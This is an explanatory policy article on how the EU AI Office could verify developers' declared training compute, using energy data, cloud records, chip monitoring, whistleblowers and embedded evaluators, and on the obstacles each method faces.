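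Energy data are most useful for verification when they come from a third party, such as the electricity supplier. Erben and colleagues suggest using either the energy figures that the AI Act requires or broader corporate environmental reports, provided the data are detailed enough. A company's annual total would not show how much energy a single training run used.

The energy entry on the EU form can be worthless as a check on declared training compute. If a developer does not know how much energy it used, the form lets it estimate the amount from the computing resources. An official who then calculates compute from the energy entry will only recover the developer's own figure.

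Cloud companies hold better evidence of compute use because they bill for it. Erben and colleagues write that a regulator could use these companies' records to infer the type of work from the hardware configuration. For example, tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast shared network, used for weeks, suggest a large training run. The regulator could also estimate the amount of work from the chips' peak speed and rental time, or more precisely from the data traffic within and between chips.

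Both methods give an upper limit on a customer's training compute, because some of the rented time goes to experiments or to serving users. This limit is much stronger evidence that a developer stayed below the threshold than that it crossed it. At full 16-bit speed, 10^25 FLOP takes about 117,000 H100-days, so a developer that rented fewer could not have reached the threshold without a faster number format or other chips. If a developer rented 900,000 H100-days and declared 9×10^24 FLOP, the records would show that it could have trained a larger model, but not that it did.

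To find undeclared models, the regulator could require cloud companies to identify customers with access to large amounts of compute, much as banks already check customers to prevent money laundering. The companies could record each customer's owners, corporate structure and purpose. Officials could then compare the names with the notices that developers had sent to the Commission. A company could rent from several providers to stay below the limit at each, so the regulator would have to combine the providers' records.

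A map of large clusters would cover developers that own their chips. Erben and colleagues suggest building one from company announcements, reports by cluster owners and records of large chip sales. Satellite images and energy monitoring could reveal unreported sites, but Erben and colleagues would use them only as a last resort, for companies suspected of persistent fraud. Outside researchers already use satellite images for their own estimates, though, so the AI Office would not be escalating much by looking at the same images.

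### Test scores, employees and chips

A model can be scored on standard tests without technical information from the developer. Erben and colleagues recommend investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, including spot checks on models that seem clearly below the threshold. The AI Office can also demand access to a model and run tests of its choosing.

Test scores are poor proof of under-reporting because they give only rough estimates of compute. A developer that has found a better training method looks as if it has under-reported, while one that wasted half its compute on a disappointing model attracts no attention. A high score should lead only to a request for logs.

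Employees can reveal details about training compute that no estimate would. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, as Mätzler reports, and the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches. Erben and colleagues would include the staff of cloud companies among potential whistleblowers, since they may know that a customer ran a very large job even if they know nothing about the model. An engineer can expose a false total with one spreadsheet, but many of the people who have such records work in the United States, where an EU directive gives them little protection against dismissal.

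Monitoring built into chips would come closest to measuring training compute directly. In the proposal that Erben and colleagues describe, each chip logs its activity, inspectors regularly examine the logs, and authorities track chips through the supply chain so that a developer cannot train on unrecorded ones. This could expose both an understated total and an undeclared run. In 2025, Erben and colleagues judged that the necessary technology was not available and that a full system would need the cooperation of governments, chip makers, cloud companies and developers worldwide. It would also take years for monitored chips to replace the millions already in use.

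### Objections

About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the AI Office cannot count on inspecting the machines or compelling the companies that run them. According to Erben and colleagues, its legal authority to obtain cloud records is unclear even inside the EU. But the Commission can take a model off the EU market, which gives it some leverage over the developer, if not the data centre.

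Erben and colleagues propose that a developer could voluntarily ask its cloud company for usage records and submit them as proof of its declared figure. The cloud company would have no legal duty to agree. An honest developer with a total near the threshold would have good reason to submit records, but a dishonest one would decline, which would at most give the AI Office a reason to question the developer more closely.

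Cloud records are not independent evidence when the developer owns the cloud. When Google trains a model in its own data centres, the records come from Google, which also designs many of the chips. The same problem affects any developer that belongs to, or works closely with, its supplier of computing power. Officials would have to rely on less direct evidence, such as electricity bills and construction records, or send someone to inspect the logs. These companies also have the largest training runs, for which independent cloud records, the most convenient form of outside evidence, would be most valuable.

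Cloud companies may refuse to share records because their customers want their training projects kept confidential. To check a compute figure, though, the regulator needs only the type and number of chips, the hours they ran and perhaps their average activity. None of that exposes a model's design or data, and the law requires officials to protect trade secrets. The objection is stronger before a release, when a rival could infer what is coming even from the size of a rental, but a regulator could usually wait until afterwards to check the final total.

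The AI Office must also find staff for this work. Before enforcement began, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Aggressive projections had hundreds of models passing 10^25 FLOP by 2026, or several per member of the safety staff. Officials could compare the entries on every model's form, since this takes minutes, but they would have to reserve the much slower examination of logs for totals near the threshold and inconsistent entries.

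### Evaluators inside the companies

Erben and colleagues warn that even with two estimates, a regulator cannot detect careful fraud from documents alone. Direct verification requires someone independent with access to the hardware. Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted outsiders who might be able to do this. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR access similar to that of its own employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope.

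It is unclear whether any of these evaluators may examine compute records or report what they find. Employee-like access might include training logs, but companies often restrict their own staff's access to such information. Publication is less likely, because Anthropic can require narrow redactions and has previously treated its compute as proprietary, and OpenAI can remove confidential information.

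An evaluator could compare the figure a developer declared to the European AI Office with the logs, check how the developer measured utilisation, and state publicly whether the figure was accurate to within, say, 10%, without publishing the total. The Office's workshop on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk would be an obvious place to propose this.
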